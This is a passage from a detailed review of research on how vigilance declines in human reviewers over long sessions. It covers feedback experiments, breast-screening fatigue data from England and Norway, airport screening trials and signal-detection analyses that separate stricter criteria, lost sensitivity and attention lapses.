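Extra effort can hide fatigue only if people have effort to spare. Mackworth's observers seemed to, since they detected more signals after being told by telephone to try harder. *Periodic performance feedback and cognitive ability interactively mitigate the vigilance decrement* (Robison, Flores and Rudd, 2026) reports much larger tests of the same idea.

In their first experiment, 595 students watched characters flash on a patterned background about once a second, each for 40 milliseconds. They had to press a key for every zero and ignore the letter D, which appeared both forwards and backwards. One character in six was a zero. The nine-minute task had five blocks, with a ten-second pause after each. During the pause, half of the students saw their score for that block, which was their detection rate minus their false alarm rate. The others saw only a countdown.

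On average, d' fell by 0.17 per block among students who received no score and by 0.03 among those who did. Part of this difference came from an improvement after the first score. From the second block onwards, both groups declined, though the feedback group declined less. In a second experiment, 99 students did a task twice as long. Both groups got worse between the first block and the last, but the decline was less than half as large with feedback (0.40 in standardised units, compared with 1.09).

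Both groups had the same pauses, so the feedback group did not get more rest, and seeing a score cannot restore capacity that has run out. Robison and colleagues therefore argue that much of the usual decline occurs because people give the task less attention, even though they have as much available as before. They acknowledge that resource theorists could reply that capacity did run down in both groups, and feedback merely led people to devote enough of what was left to the task.

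However, feedback made no difference in a third experiment, which tested 281 students. These students attended a more selective university, had higher scores on reasoning tests and did better on the task from the start. In the combined data, feedback helped people with lower reasoning scores most and those with the highest scores hardly at all. The researchers had not planned this analysis, and the students also differed in where they did the experiment, so reasoning ability may not explain the result. Feedback may do little for people who already perform well, which could include experienced reviewers.

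The groups of students reported similar motivation in all three experiments, so it would be unfair to call them lazy. The third experiment measured motivation before, during and after the task. Robison's team suspects that people do not fully notice their own decline and that a score draws their attention to it. In Hockey's terms, the score would perform part of the monitor's function. This explanation is hard to reconcile with some older experiments in which people also improved when the feedback was false, because an invented score cannot show people how well they are doing.

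These results partly support the view that effort hides fatigue. They suggest that many people can keep up their detection by giving a task more attention, as the view requires. But the students without feedback didn't do this on their own, and their scores clearly fell, so compensation is evidently not automatic. According to Robison and colleagues, Hockey's later work connects fatigue with demanding tasks over which people feel little control, and these students had no say over the pace or the material. The experiments also did not measure strain or bodily arousal, so they cannot show whether either rose in the students who kept up their performance.

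### Can the model be wrong?

In Hockey's model, a tired person may either add effort or lower the target. Added effort can then explain a steady score, and a lower target can explain a falling one. If effort is inferred only from the score, no score could count against the model, and "effort" would add little to a description of the score.

The muscle-recording study shows how easily this can happen. Salomone's team linked the steady accuracy in the first task to added effort and the changes in the second to withdrawn effort. Both could be true, since people might well try hard for 24 minutes and then give up. But the researchers did not track effort independently during either task, and they acknowledge that their evidence for withdrawal was indirect.

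Defenders of the model can reply that it predicts effort and performance together. If a task becomes harder for someone and their score stays level, their effort should rise. If a sound measure of effort doesn't rise, the model has failed in that case. Robert Wilkinson came close to such a test in 1962, when he reported that people who had gone without sleep for 32 to 56 hours did better on a vigilance task if the tension in their forearm muscles had risen more. This is stronger evidence than a steady average because it links a bodily sign of effort to each person's performance. It is still a correlation, and the people whose tension rose more may have coped better with sleep loss for some other reason.

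This reply depends on a sound measure of effort, which researchers don't yet have. Borghetti and colleagues used electrical activity at the front of the brain, at roughly 70 to 100 cycles per second, as an index of effort during a short vigilance task. In some respects it behaved as they expected, and a computer model that included it matched people's performance at least as well as one without it. But it did not track the slowing of people's responses over time. They concluded that the relationship between brain activity and behaviour could not capture the full range of fatigue effects. That may be right, but if researchers can always blame the measure when a prediction fails, the original objection applies again.

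Borghetti's team also notes that Hockey's original theory did not specify how time on task affects the system. An auditor therefore cannot use it to estimate how long a particular reviewer can keep compensating, or how much warning to expect before detection drops.

The claim that a particular reviewer is compensating is easier to test than the model as a whole, if researchers specify in advance where the side effects of compensating should appear. If a reviewer's detection rate is steady, their side tasks are complete, their methods have not changed and they report no more effort than usual, the natural conclusion is that they are coping well. Anyone who still claims that there is a hidden side effect needs to say what evidence would change their mind.

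## The view that experienced reviewers at their own pace keep detecting

A steady detection rate can also mean that a reviewer's vigilance has not declined. A radiologist who reads mammograms has done the same kind of search for years, can look at each image for as long as necessary, and can stop to rest. Mackworth's observers had none of these advantages. On this view, reviewers who have them keep finding faults at the same rate for hours, and an auditor who sees a flat detection rate should conclude that they are still vigilant.

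### A million mammograms

The main evidence comes from breast screening in England. In *Fatigue and vigilance in medical experts detecting breast cancer* (2024), Sian Taylor-Phillips and her co-authors analysed the decisions of 360 experts on mammograms from 1,069,566 women at 46 screening centres. The experts were radiologists, breast clinicians and specially qualified radiographers, and each had to read mammograms from at least 5,000 women a year. Two experts examine every woman's images and decide whether to recall her for further tests. The researchers used only the first expert's decisions because at most centres the second expert could see the first's decision.

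The researchers measured time on task by the number of women whose images an expert had examined since the last break. They counted 20 minutes without entering a decision as a break, and repeated the analysis with limits of 10, 60, 180 and 480 minutes. They followed the experts up to the 200th case, which took most of them about two hours or more to reach. The table gives the estimates from their statistical model, which start at the second case because they could not time the first.

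| Cases since the last break | Women recalled | Average time per woman | Cancers found per 1,000 women |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 4.66% | 73.7 seconds | 7.08 |
| 40 | 3.99% | 64.0 seconds | 6.96 |
| 100 | 3.69% | 60.6 seconds | 6.75 |
| 200 | 3.24% | 55.1 seconds | 6.43 |

By the end, the experts recalled 30% fewer women and spent 25% less time on each case. Nearly all of the drop in recalls was among women without cancer. In a programme that screens two million women a year, the difference between the first and last recall rates would amount to 28,400 recalls a year. The researchers found no significant change in the number of cancers detected, so they concluded that the experts had become more accurate.

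Breaks partly reversed the change. Experts initially recalled about 5% of women after breaks of at least eight hours, compared with 4.7% when shorter breaks were included. Taylor-Phillips, Clarke and colleagues (2012), in *Fatigue and performance in interpreting breast screening mammograms*, had earlier found a hint of this in the records of seven readers at one centre, who recalled more women in the first ten cases after a break than in the next ten.

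The trend is unlikely to have arisen because the women at the front of each list had more suspicious images. The lists were alphabetical by surname, and the records came from a trial in which, for about half of the lists, one expert worked from the top and the other from the bottom. If the order of the women explained the trend, recalls would have fallen in one direction and risen in the other. Recalls and reading time fell in both directions, although the comparison stops at the 60th case. The trend also appeared when the researchers looked only at sessions of a given minimum length, so it did not arise because the experts who read long sessions were stricter or faster to begin with.

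### A stricter criterion and a shorter search

To explain the pattern, the researchers used a model that Jeremy Wolfe and colleagues had developed to explain why people miss more targets when targets are rare. In this model, a person searching an image picks a region, decides whether it looks suspicious enough to report, and moves on if it doesn't. The search ends when the person reaches a quitting threshold, the point at which looking further no longer seems worthwhile.

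During a session, the experts may therefore start to demand more evidence before they recall a woman, which is a higher criterion, and they may also give up the search sooner. Both changes could happen without the experts becoming worse at telling cancer from healthy tissue, and d', which measures that ability, did not change noticeably between the early and late parts of a session.

Experts who search for less time may not miss many more cancers if they look in the right places first. Experienced readers can sometimes tell within a quarter of a second that an image contains something abnormal, and this impression may guide the rest of their search. The six laboratory studies that Taylor-Phillips and colleagues reanalysed in 2014 offer some support. Eye-tracking records showed that, over the course of 50 mammograms, eight American radiologists came to spend about 0.6 seconds less on each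 location they examined. The time they took to first look at an abnormality did not change significantly. They seem to have spent less time checking suspicious areas but found them as quickly as before.

Reviewers who become stricter about whom they recall would normally miss some cancers. The researchers suggest that the English experts recall so many women that, when they become stricter, they stop recalling those with the faintest signs, few of whom have cancer. Some of these women do have cancer, though, so the claim that the experts kept detecting as well as before depends on how small a loss the data could have revealed.

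### How large a loss the data leave open

*Fatigue and vigilance in medical experts detecting breast cancer* reports an odds ratio of 0.998 for every five extra cases, with a 95% interval from 0.994 to 1.0008. Odds are the chance that something happens divided by the chance that it doesn't, and a ratio of 1 would mean no change. The sentence with this figure mentions both cancers found per thousand women and the share of all cancers that the experts caught, but the supplement shows that the ratio is for cancers found per thousand women. If cancer was equally common throughout the lists, the share caught would fall by the same percentage as the number found per thousand.

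A ratio of 0.998 looks negligible, but there are almost 40 steps of five cases between the second case and the 200th, and the changes multiply. With the unrounded figures from the supplement:

- best estimate: 0.99755^39.6 ≈ 0.91
- lower end: 0.99434^39.6 ≈ 0.80
- upper end: 1.00078^39.6 ≈ 1.03

(The rounded ratio of 0.998 would give 0.92.) Because cancer is rare, the odds of finding one nearly equal the probability. So the best estimate is that experts found 9% fewer cancers at the 200th case than at the start, but the data are compatible with anything from a 20% loss to a 3% gain.

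About 10.1 women per thousand had a cancer that screening found or that symptoms revealed within three years. The first experts found 7.4 per thousand, or roughly 73% of these cancers. An expert who started at 73% would catch 66% by the 200th case on the best estimate, with a full range of 58% to 75%. The range is wide even though the study included a million women, because only about 7,700 of the cases in this analysis were cancers that the first expert had found.

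The other definitions of a break give more reassuring estimates, from a 4% loss to a 3% gain, but each interval still includes a loss of about 12% or more. The study therefore neither shows a loss among the experts nor rules one out.

The data are more informative about the kind of loss that laboratory researchers usually report. In the experiments that Teichner pooled, detection fell by an average of 10 percentage points, nearly all of it within 35 minutes. The English experts needed at least 35 minutes for 60 cases. After 60 cases, the same calculation gives a loss of 3%, or 6% at the pessimistic end, and 6% of 73% is between four and five percentage points. The calculation assumes a constant rate of change, so it could smooth out a sudden early drop, but a drop as large as Teichner's looks unlikely.

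If the experts merely became stricter, which is the researchers' explanation, they should also have missed a few more cancers. On the figures above, the false alarm rate fell from about 4.0% to 2.6%. If d' stayed constant and the two bell curves had the same width, a criterion shift of that size would lower the detection rate from 73% to about 66%, almost exactly the best estimate. Real mammograms may not follow these curves, and the agreement could be a coincidence, but a stricter criterion should still lower detection somewhat.

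An accuracy score would not show whether the experts were still finding as many cancers. By the 200th case, they were making about 13 fewer false alarms per thousand women. Their accuracy would therefore have risen by more than one percentage point even if they had found 20% fewer cancers, or 1.4 fewer per thousand women.

### A similar decline in Norway

Backmann, Larsen and colleagues (2021), in *Does it matter for the radiologists' performance whether they read short or long batches*, appear to contradict the English result. They analysed 2.9 million readings by 148 radiologists in Norway's screening programme, where a batch ended when a radiologist went 15 minutes without entering a score. After adjusting for time of day and day of the week, they estimated that the radiologists correctly flagged 4.0 cancers per thousand readings at the tenth position in a batch, 3.8 at the 100th and 3.6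 at the 200th. The fall, 5% over the first 100 cases and 10% over 200, was statistically significant.

Over the same positions, the English estimates fell by about 4% and 9%, so the two results hardly conflict. One team had enough readings to distinguish a small decline from chance, and the other, with about a third as many, did not. The English researchers suggest that a stricter criterion makes radiologists miss more cancers in Norway because they start from a different balance between hits and false alarms. That is possible, but the effect may be the same in both countries.

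The other changes were similar. False alarms in Norway fell from 5.4% of readings at the tenth position to 3.9% at the 200th, and the median reading time fell from 35 seconds at the tenth to 23 seconds at the 150th. Backmann and colleagues estimated that faster reading accounted for 17% of the decline in correctly flagged cancers.

Fatigue may not explain all of the Norwegian decline. Radiologists flagged almost twice as many cancers per thousand readings in the first three positions as they did beyond the 66th. The researchers attributed this to colleagues alerting radiologists to suspicious cases so that they would read those first. The researchers left out the first three positions, but their figures suggest that some of this sorting extended further. The number of cancers flagged by at least one of the two radiologists fell from 4.6 per thousand at the tenth position to 4.3 at the 200th.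 Either there were fewer cancers to find later in the batch, or both radiologists missed more of them. The data cannot show which, because they do not include cancers that came to light after screening.

The English study avoids much of this problem through its alphabetical lists and reversed reading order. The Norwegian study has more readings, so its estimate is more precise. Together, they suggest that a small loss over long sessions is more likely than no loss.

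### The trial of reversed reading order

The English records came from a randomised trial whose designers assumed that vigilance would fall. Taylor-Phillips, Wallis and colleagues (2016), in *Effect of Using the Same vs Different Order for Second Readings*, reasoned that if both experts read a list from top to bottom, the women at the bottom would get two tired readers. If one expert started from the bottom instead, every woman would be more likely to get at least one fresh reader. When the two disagreed, a third reader or a group would decide, so a cancer that the tired expert missed could still lead to a recall.

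Reading in opposite orders made no detectable difference. The experts found cancer in 5,272 of 596,642 women when they read in opposite orders, and in 5,212 of 597,505 when they read in the same order. The researchers had planned the trial to detect one extra cancer per 2,000 women. The upper end of their confidence interval was one extra cancer per 2,500, so they could reasonably rule out a benefit of that size.

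The trial is a weaker test of whether individual experts tire. The typical list had 35 women, which takes about 20 minutes at the median pace. Many experts read several lists in a row, so someone starting a new list might already have been working for an hour. At 30 of the 46 centres, the second expert could see the first one's decision. The title of a summary from NIHR, the public body that funded the trial, therefore goes further than the evidence: *Accuracy of staff who read mammograms doesn’t decline over time*. The summary itself limits the findings to programmes in which two readers examine each woman's images. The trial and the 2024 analysis share their data, so they are not two independent results.

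### Longer sessions at an airport

European rules limit baggage screeners to 20 minutes of continuous X-ray inspection. For *Time on task and task load in visual inspection* (2023), Buser, Schwaninger and colleagues obtained permission to relax the limit for four months at an international airport. They randomly assigned screeners to work for about 20 minutes or for up to 60, with the option of stopping earlier if they felt tired or could not concentrate. The researchers measured detection using pictures of prohibited articles that software inserted into the X-ray images of real bags.

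The 22 screeners with longer sessions detected 85.5% of the seeded items, and the 19 with the usual limit detected 85.7%. Those working longer reported no more distress and felt more engaged. This is encouraging, but detection rates varied so much between screeners that a comparison this small could have missed a true difference of about four percentage points. The rates are also averaged over whole sessions, which had a mean length of 35 minutes in the longer group, so they are weak evidence of how well screeners detect items in the 60th minute.

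In the longer sessions, detection did not decline significantly at a low or average pace, but it fell as the session went on when screeners had to inspect many bags per minute. They also decided faster and sent fewer bags for a manual search. Buser and colleagues describe a similar result that Meuter and Lacherez published in 2016 for another airport. The detection rate there stayed level at a slower pace, but when screeners inspected more than 5.4 images a minute, it fell from 94% to 92% after 20 minutes and to 87% after 30.

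The airport study only partly tested self-chosen sessions. Screeners had at most 20 seconds per bag, and they ended just 129 of the longer group's 1,170 sessions early for reasons of their own. Afterwards, they said on average that screening became difficult after about 39 minutes and that the best session length was about 32 minutes, so people allowed to work for an hour may well want to stop after about half that time.

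### Do laboratories create the decrement?

Vigilance falls reliably in experiments, even if it barely falls in breast screening. The psychologist Peter Hancock argued in 2013 that the experiments themselves may cause the decline. In the title of his paper, he called such effects "iatrogenically created", after the medical term for harm caused by treatment.

*Fatigue and vigilance in medical experts detecting breast cancer* develops this argument. In a typical vigilance experiment, someone else decides what the participant should look for, how long each signal lasts, when the next one comes and when to rest. Nobody suffers if the participant misses a signal. A mammogram stays on the screen, and its reader can choose when to take a break and presumably wants to find the cancer. If these differences prevent a decline, then the usual experiment measures how people respond to those imposed conditions,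 and its results will not carry over to most skilled work.

In the six reanalysed radiology studies, detection fell most steeply for chest CT scans, which scrolled past at a fixed speed. That fits this argument, but those sessions were also much longer than the mammogram sessions, in which detection did not fall significantly, so pace is only one possible reason. Taylor-Phillips and colleagues suggested that detection may improve while a reader warms up, then level off, and decline only in long sessions. If so, comparing only the beginning and end of a session could miss a decline from the peak in between.

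Evidence from outside the laboratory is mixed. In a study of 16 military radar operators, researchers mixed simulated aircraft into live air traffic and found no decline. A Royal Air Force report from 1944, before Mackworth published his clock experiment, described declines among working radar operators after 30 minutes when they were looking for submarines and after 45 when they were looking for aircraft. The report gave few details of its methods, but the operators were at war and had every reason to try.

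Laboratory conditions do not always produce a decline either. Buser, Sterchi and Schwaninger (2020) had professional screeners inspect simulated X-ray images for 60 minutes, and their performance did not get worse, with or without breaks. In an earlier laboratory study of professionals by Ghylin and colleagues, detections and false alarms both fell after the first of four hours. Hancock's argument is therefore stronger as a claim about conditions than about laboratories, because brief signals, an imposed pace and no control over rest can all occur in real jobs and be absent from laboratory studies.

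### Pace, breaks and motivation

The English result applies most directly to people who control their own work, but that control also limits what it can show. Experts could stop when they felt tired, so the decisions at the 200th case come from people who chose to carry on, some of whom may have been unusually fresh that day. Looking only at sessions of a minimum length doesn't remove this bias, because everyone who reached the 200th case had still decided not to stop sooner. If experts stop before their detection suffers, the curve will stay flat even though they would have missed more cancers if made to continue.

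The sessions also included some rest, because the main analysis counted only breaks of at least 20 minutes. The researchers measured how many cases people had read since such a break, not how long they had been awake or at work. Their result is therefore compatible with the lower accuracy that Krupinski's team found after a full day of reading.

Motivation is harder to separate from supervision. According to Taylor-Phillips and colleagues, screening readers in England audit their results against those of their peers and take a test set every year, and each centre holds a monthly review of cancers that appeared between screening rounds. An expert who becomes too strict about what counts as suspicious may eventually learn of the cancers missed as a result. Reviewers who never find out what they missed could be just as experienced and committed but would not get this correction.

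The researchers also did not measure effort, so the experts could have kept up their detection by trying harder, as Hockey's model allows. Their faster decisions make this less plausible, though a person can concentrate harder for a shorter time.

Even within breast imaging, the safe length of a session probably depends on the task. *Optimising the diagnostic accuracy of First post-contrAst SubtracTed breast MRI (FAST MRI)*, a training study of readers learning to interpret a shortened form of MRI scan, reports that overall accuracy tended to worsen when readers examined more than 50 scans in one batch. Each scan contains more images than a mammogram, which may tire readers sooner. The English researchers recommend letting mammogram readers examine up to 200 cases in a row if they wish. They expect their findings to apply mainly to other self-paced work in radiology and pathology, and they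 warn against assuming the same for other tasks.

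## Whether tired reviewers see less, flag less or stop attending

The English mammogram experts recalled fewer women as a session went on, apparently because they wanted more evidence before recalling anyone. A contract reviewer who adopts a stricter criterion in this way has doubts about a weak liability clause but doesn't raise them. Detections can also fall because a reviewer's discriminability (d') has dropped, so the reviewer is less able to tell a weak clause from an adequate one. A reviewer who lapses decides without attending to the clause at all, perhaps by turning the page while thinking about something else.

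Researchers have disagreed about these causes since they first tried to separate them. *The vigilance decrement* describes two papers from 1963 that reached opposite conclusions. Donald Broadbent and Margaret Gregory found that observers only became stricter over time, while Jane Mackworth and a colleague found that d' fell. In the same year, Jerison and Pickett suggested that observers sometimes don't attend to the display at all.

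### Why the cause matters

If the tired reviewer who catches 75% of faults instead of 90% has only become more reluctant to flag, they can still tell faults from sound items as well as they did when rested. A supervisor can ask them to flag anything doubtful, or remind them how common faults are, and they can go back to catching 90% with the same 5% false alarm rate.

The same request would work badly for a reviewer whose d' has fallen from 2.93 to 1.71, because they would have to flag a third of all sound items to catch 90% of the faults again. It would be better to make the judgement easier, for instance by allowing more time or showing the standard next to the item so that the reviewer doesn't have to remember it.

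Neither remedy helps with items the reviewer never properly looked at. A reviewer who passes one item in five without attending to it can catch at most 80% of the faults, however careful they are with the rest. Shorter sessions might reduce the lapses, and a second reader would cover some of them. If two readers each lapse independently on 20% of items, they both lapse on only 4%.

One remedy may affect several causes, so an improvement after a break or feedback doesn't show what had gone wrong. Breaks might reduce lapses, but the English experts also recalled more women after a break. When Robison and colleagues showed students their scores, the students' d' fell less and their criterion shifted less.

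### The trouble with very few false alarms

Expert opinion on d' has changed more than once. In 1977 John Swets, one of the developers of signal detection theory, concluded from the experiments of the time that observers consistently became stricter and that d' was not very likely to fall. A 1995 meta-analysis by See and colleagues found that d' fell in most of the 138 conditions it covered. Many researchers came to regard lower d' as the main cause of the vigilance decrement in fast tasks that load memory.

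Thomson, Besner and Smilek argued in 2016 that much of the evidence that observers become worse at discriminating was unsound, because people in vigilance experiments make hardly any false alarms. False alarms normally help to show whether an observer has become stricter about what to report, which reduces them, or worse at discriminating, which tends to increase them. When observers make almost none to begin with, the number can't fall noticeably even if they do become stricter.

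Suppose an observer catches 90% of signals and wrongly reports one non-signal in 1,000, which gives a d' of 4.37. The observer then becomes stricter with no change in d', catching 75% of signals and wrongly reporting about one non-signal in 9,000. In a block of 200 non-signals, the observer will usually make no false alarms before or after the change. Because z has no finite value at a rate of zero, researchers substitute a small rate, such as half a false alarm per block. The computed d' then drops from 4.09 to 3.48, although the true d' is still 4.37.

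To get more false alarms, Thomson's team gave people a 12-minute online task in which they watched a series of words and responded to the names of four-legged animals. One version included 50 "lures", the names of animals that do not have four legs. The criterion became stricter whether the researchers counted all false alarms or only those to lures, but d' fell only when they counted all of them. They concluded that a stricter criterion can be mistaken for a loss of d'.

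In *A Critical Examination of the Research and Theoretical Underpinnings* (2017), Fraulini, Hancock and colleagues replied that the problem affects both measures. Researchers calculate the criterion from the same two rates as d', so false alarms that are too rare to measure d' are also too rare to measure the criterion. The example above supports this, since the observer's true criterion rises by 0.61 but the computed one rises by only 0.30. A shortage of false alarms is therefore a reason to distrust both measures, and does not support the claim that only the criterion changed.

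They also objected to the lures, because observers had to tell apart three kinds of item (ordinary words, lures and targets) and may have used two cut-offs. The usual formulas are for two kinds of item, so they don't describe this task. Another objection was that people did the task online, so nobody knew where they were or who was with them. The same five researchers later weakened this objection somewhat by giving the word task to 130 people in a laboratory and partly replicating the original results (*Can vigilance tasks be administered online*, Claypoole, Neigel and colleagues, 2019).

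Fraulini and colleagues rely heavily on the 1995 meta-analysis, which found a large average loss of d'. But if many of its experiments had too few false alarms, they share the same bias, and averaging does not remove it. Mackworth and her colleague's 1963 result is harder to dismiss because their observers made plenty of false alarms in most versions of the task. The observers' d' also fell when they had to choose between alternatives, a method that makes the criterion irrelevant because the observer always has to pick one.

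Fraulini's team agrees with the other side that a shortage of false alarms limits what d' can show, that observers become stricter, and that some people do not stay willingly engaged. The team disputes that these changes can explain vigilance loss in place of a fall in d'.

### Lapses that pass for lost discriminability

Even with plenty of false alarms, d' can be misleading. Suppose that a reviewer flags 90% of faulty items and 5% of sound ones when attending. Late in the day, they lapse on 20% of items and pass all of those. Their rates become:

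- detection rate: 80% × 90% = 72%
- false alarm rate: 80% × 5% = 4%

The usual formulas now give a d' of 2.33, down from 2.93, and a criterion of 0.58, up from 0.18. The reviewer judges every item they attend to exactly as well as before, but an analyst would conclude from these values that the reviewer had become worse at recognising faults and more reluctant to report them. At 2% prevalence, the reviewer's accuracy would rise from 94.9% to 95.5%, because the lapses prevent more false alarms than they cause misses.

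These two rates alone cannot settle the matter, because a fully attentive reviewer with a d' of 2.33 and a criterion of 0.58 would produce the same ones. Gyles, Yamani and McCarley explain in *Computational Modeling Reveals Minimal Vigilance Changes in a Cognitive Monitoring Task* that two observed rates are not enough to work out four unknowns: d', the criterion, the lapse rate and the guess rate, which is the share of lapses that end in a flag.

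The computed d' depends heavily on the guess rate. If the reviewer flagged half of the items they lapsed on, they would catch 82% of the faults but wrongly flag 14% of sound items, and d' would fall further, to about 2.0.

Lapses may therefore explain some of the lower d' found in tired people. They could explain the falling d' of Robison's students, which would fit the researchers' own view that the students were paying less attention to the task. They could also explain the lower accuracy of Krupinski's radiologists. The measure her team used does not depend on the criterion, but it would still fall if readers attended to fewer of the images.

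### What a psychometric curve adds

To separate the causes, researchers need faults that vary in how obvious they are. They can then plot the chance that a person flags an item against how obvious its fault is. This psychometric curve is usually S-shaped, because people rarely flag very subtle faults, nearly always flag very obvious ones, and are inconsistent in between.

Gyles and colleagues describe the chance of flagging an item with this formula:

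chance of flagging = (1 − lapse rate) × Φ((strength − cut-off) / noise) + lapse rate × guess rate

Noise is how much a person's impression of the same item varies from one occasion to the next, so more noise means a lower d'. Φ gives the percentage of the standard bell curve that lies below a given point.

A hypothetical inspector should reject metal parts with scratches longer than 5 mm. When rested, the inspector has a cut-off of 5 mm, noise of 2 mm and no lapses. The table shows how often the rested inspector would reject parts with scratches of four lengths, and how each cause would change those rates.

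| Inspector | 3 mm | 5 mm | 7 mm | 13 mm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rested | 16% | 50% | 84% | 100% |
| Stricter criterion (cut-off of 7 mm) | 2% | 16% | 50% | 100% |
| Lower d' (noise of 4 mm) | 31% | 50% | 69% | 98% |
| Lapses on 20% of parts, passing them all | 13% | 40% | 67% | 80% |

A stricter criterion moves the curve to the right, because the inspector needs a longer scratch before rejecting a part but still catches every obvious one. Lower d' flattens the slope, because the inspector confuses short scratches with long ones. Lapses lower the top of the curve, because an inspector who isn't attending will miss a scratch of any length.

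At 7 mm, lower d' and lapses reduce detection to almost the same level, 69% and 67%. An auditor who tested the inspector only with scratches of that length could not tell which was the cause. At 13 mm, detection is 98% with lower d' and 80% with lapses. Missing a fault that anyone paying attention would see is therefore a good sign of lapses.

A few such misses are normal. *Developing Bayesian adaptive methods for estimating sensitivity thresholds (d′)*, a paper about measuring vision, assumes a lapse rate of 2% to account for blinks and slips of the finger. If half of those lapses end in a "yes", the highest possible rate of "yes" responses is 99%.

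### Experiments with dots and arrows

A vigilance experiment contains few signals, and researchers have to divide them between early and late blocks and among several signal strengths, which leaves too little data from one person for a reliable curve. McCarley and Yamani (2020), in *Hierarchical Bayesian Psychometric Curves Reveal Mechanisms of The Vigilance Decrement*, therefore combined 99 people's data in a statistical model. The participants judged for 20 minutes whether the gap between two dots was wider than a set limit, and the researchers compared the first four minutes with the last four.

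*Psychometric Curves Reveal Three Mechanisms of Vigilance Decrement* (2021) found all three changes: people became stricter, lapsed more often and became worse at telling wide gaps from narrow ones. The results partly support both sides of the debate, because d' can fall but lapses also contribute to the decrement.

Román-Caballero, Martín-Arévalo and Lupiáñez responded in *Changes in Response Criterion and Lapse Rate as General Mechanisms* (2022) by reanalysing data from 553 people who had done a different task. In this task, described in *The ANTI-Vea-UGR Platform*, participants watch for the central arrow in a display to appear out of line vertically. In this much larger sample, people again became stricter about reporting a target and lapsed more, but d' did not change.

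The commentary suggests that memory explains the difference. People who judge a gap against a set limit have to remember the limit, and their memory of it may become less exact over time. In the arrow task, they can see whether the arrow is out of line. If this explanation is right, the people in the 2021 experiment saw the dots as well as ever but made more mistakes because they remembered the limit less exactly. Showing an example of the limit on the screen might prevent those mistakes.

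Researchers later replicated the gap task several times, reporting their evidence as Bayes factors, which measure how many times better one hypothesis predicts the data than another. By convention, a factor below 3 is "anecdotal" evidence, one above 10 is "strong" and one above 100 is "decisive". In *A hierarchical Bayesian analysis of psychometric curve changes in a vigilance task*, Gyles and colleagues (2021) tested 129 people online. They found decisive evidence of more lapses, strong evidence of a stricter criterion and only anecdotal evidence of lower d'.

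In *Psychometric curves reveal changes in bias, lapse rate, and guess rate*, Gyles, McCarley and Yamani (2023) report two further online experiments, with 102 and 192 people. They found decisive evidence that people became stricter, lapsed more and were less likely to guess "yes" during a lapse, but no strong evidence for or against a change in sensitivity (d'). Inman, Sato and colleagues (2023) published their plan before collecting data for *Bias and Lapses Control Vigilance Decrement but Not Sensitivity, Again*. They again attributed most of the decline to the criterion and lapses.

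An inconclusive result does not rule out a small loss of d', but the preprint *Deconstructing the Vigilance Decrement* reports decisive evidence against one. Its 356 participants also judged gaps between two dots, but under conditions meant to make d' fall. Moving visual noise partly obscured the dots, and a new pair appeared 40 times a minute. Participants became stricter, lapsed more and guessed "yes" less often, but they distinguished wide gaps from narrow ones as well at the end as at the beginning.

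This result also casts doubt on the commentary's explanation. The participants again had to compare each gap with a remembered limit, so a fading memory should have lowered their d' as well. The preprint instead attributes the apparent loss of d' in an earlier study, probably the 2021 one, to an unsuitable statistical model. A model that leaves out something people do, such as guessing "yes" during some lapses, can give the wrong slope for the curve.

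The experiments gave similar results for the criterion and lapses, but they are not fully independent because McCarley and Yamani took part in all the published gap-judging experiments. The commentary is valuable because a different team found much the same pattern with a different task.

### Reading numbers

Judging gaps between dots has little in common with reviewing documents or data, but the number-reading experiment by Gyles and colleagues came closer. In it, 200 people acted as a cybersecurity officer online. Every 1.5 seconds they saw four three-digit numbers, each showing the activity on one server. The numbers averaged 490 when activity was normal and 510 when it was malicious, but they varied so much that people had to estimate the average of all four. One display in five was malicious. The numbers were easy to read, so mistakes came from judgement or inattention, not poor eyesight.

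The researchers compared the first and last four minutes of a 12-minute session. The detection rate fell by about 1.0 percentage point and the false alarm rate by 0.8, and both changes could easily have been due to chance. Response time, also a standard measure, did not change either.

In the fitted model, the lapse rate rose from 5% to 7%, and people flagged 56% of the displays they lapsed on, down from 70%. But the typical error in their estimates of the average fell from 8.7 to 8.0, which would raise d' on attended displays from about 1.51 to 1.56. The better estimates alone would have raised the detection rate by about one percentage point, and the changes in lapses and guesses would have lowered it by slightly more.

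The steady detection rate therefore hid a loss of attention, but a very small one. Extra effort probably does not explain the better estimates, because people trying harder should have lapsed less. Gyles and colleagues suggest that participants may have improved with practice or learned to use more of the four numbers.

Unlike in the dot experiments, people did not become stricter. The researchers think this is because the instructions gave a clear, easily remembered boundary of 500. A written rule might likewise stop professional reviewers from drifting, although the experiment had no group without a rule.

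Two features of the experiment may have made the decline look smaller than it would be in real work. The researchers excluded 20 people whose d' was below 0.25 in any part of the session. This was meant to remove anyone who had misunderstood the task, but it could also have removed people whose performance collapsed near the end. Faults were also common, at 20%. Gyles and colleagues cite another experiment with digits, in which no more than 2% of items were signals and the detection rate fell by roughly 35 percentage points between the first six minutes and the next six.

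The people in that experiment had to decide whether two digits differed by no more than one. This question has a definite answer, so anyone who attended to the digits and had enough time should have got it right. Gyles and colleagues argue that errors in such tasks are probably guesses or blunders, and that any apparent fall in d' may be spurious. Much document review also involves questions with definite answers, such as whether a contract is signed. A reviewer who overlooks a missing signature probably didn't look at the signature line.

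### Answering on every item

In most vigilance tasks, people respond only when they think they have seen a signal, so when they don't respond, researchers cannot tell whether they decided against it or weren't attending. Henri Skinner and Barry Giesbrecht studied this problem in *Beyond detection rate*, using a task in which people watch a series of images for the few that stay on the screen slightly longer.

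*Target Probability, Response Demands, and the Vigilance Decrement* (Skinner, Ruacho and colleagues, 2025) used a version of the task in which most images lasted 0.8 seconds and targets lasted 1.2 seconds. The 56 participants responded only to targets. Over time they detected fewer targets, their criterion became stricter and their d' fell. This happened whether targets made up 10%, 15% or 20% of the images.

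A year later, Skinner, Cook and colleagues (2026) had people answer "short" or "long" for every image, so a missing answer no longer counted as "short" (*Criterion shifts, not declines in sensitivity, characterize the vigilance decrement*). Over time, detections and false alarms both fell and the criterion again became stricter, but d' did not change significantly. People also left more images unanswered, but this did not account for the stricter criterion.

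The two results are consistent if some of the fall in d' in 2025 came from people who had stopped attending and so did not respond. But the experiments also differed in pace: people saw about 71 images a minute in 2025 and about 36 in 2026, when each image lasted 1.64 or 2.04 seconds. Researchers have long expected d' to fall more at a faster pace, so the difference in pace could explain the results without any lapses in attention. The 2026 data are also compatible with a small loss of d', up to about 0.06 in each five-minute block.

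### Which causes have the most support

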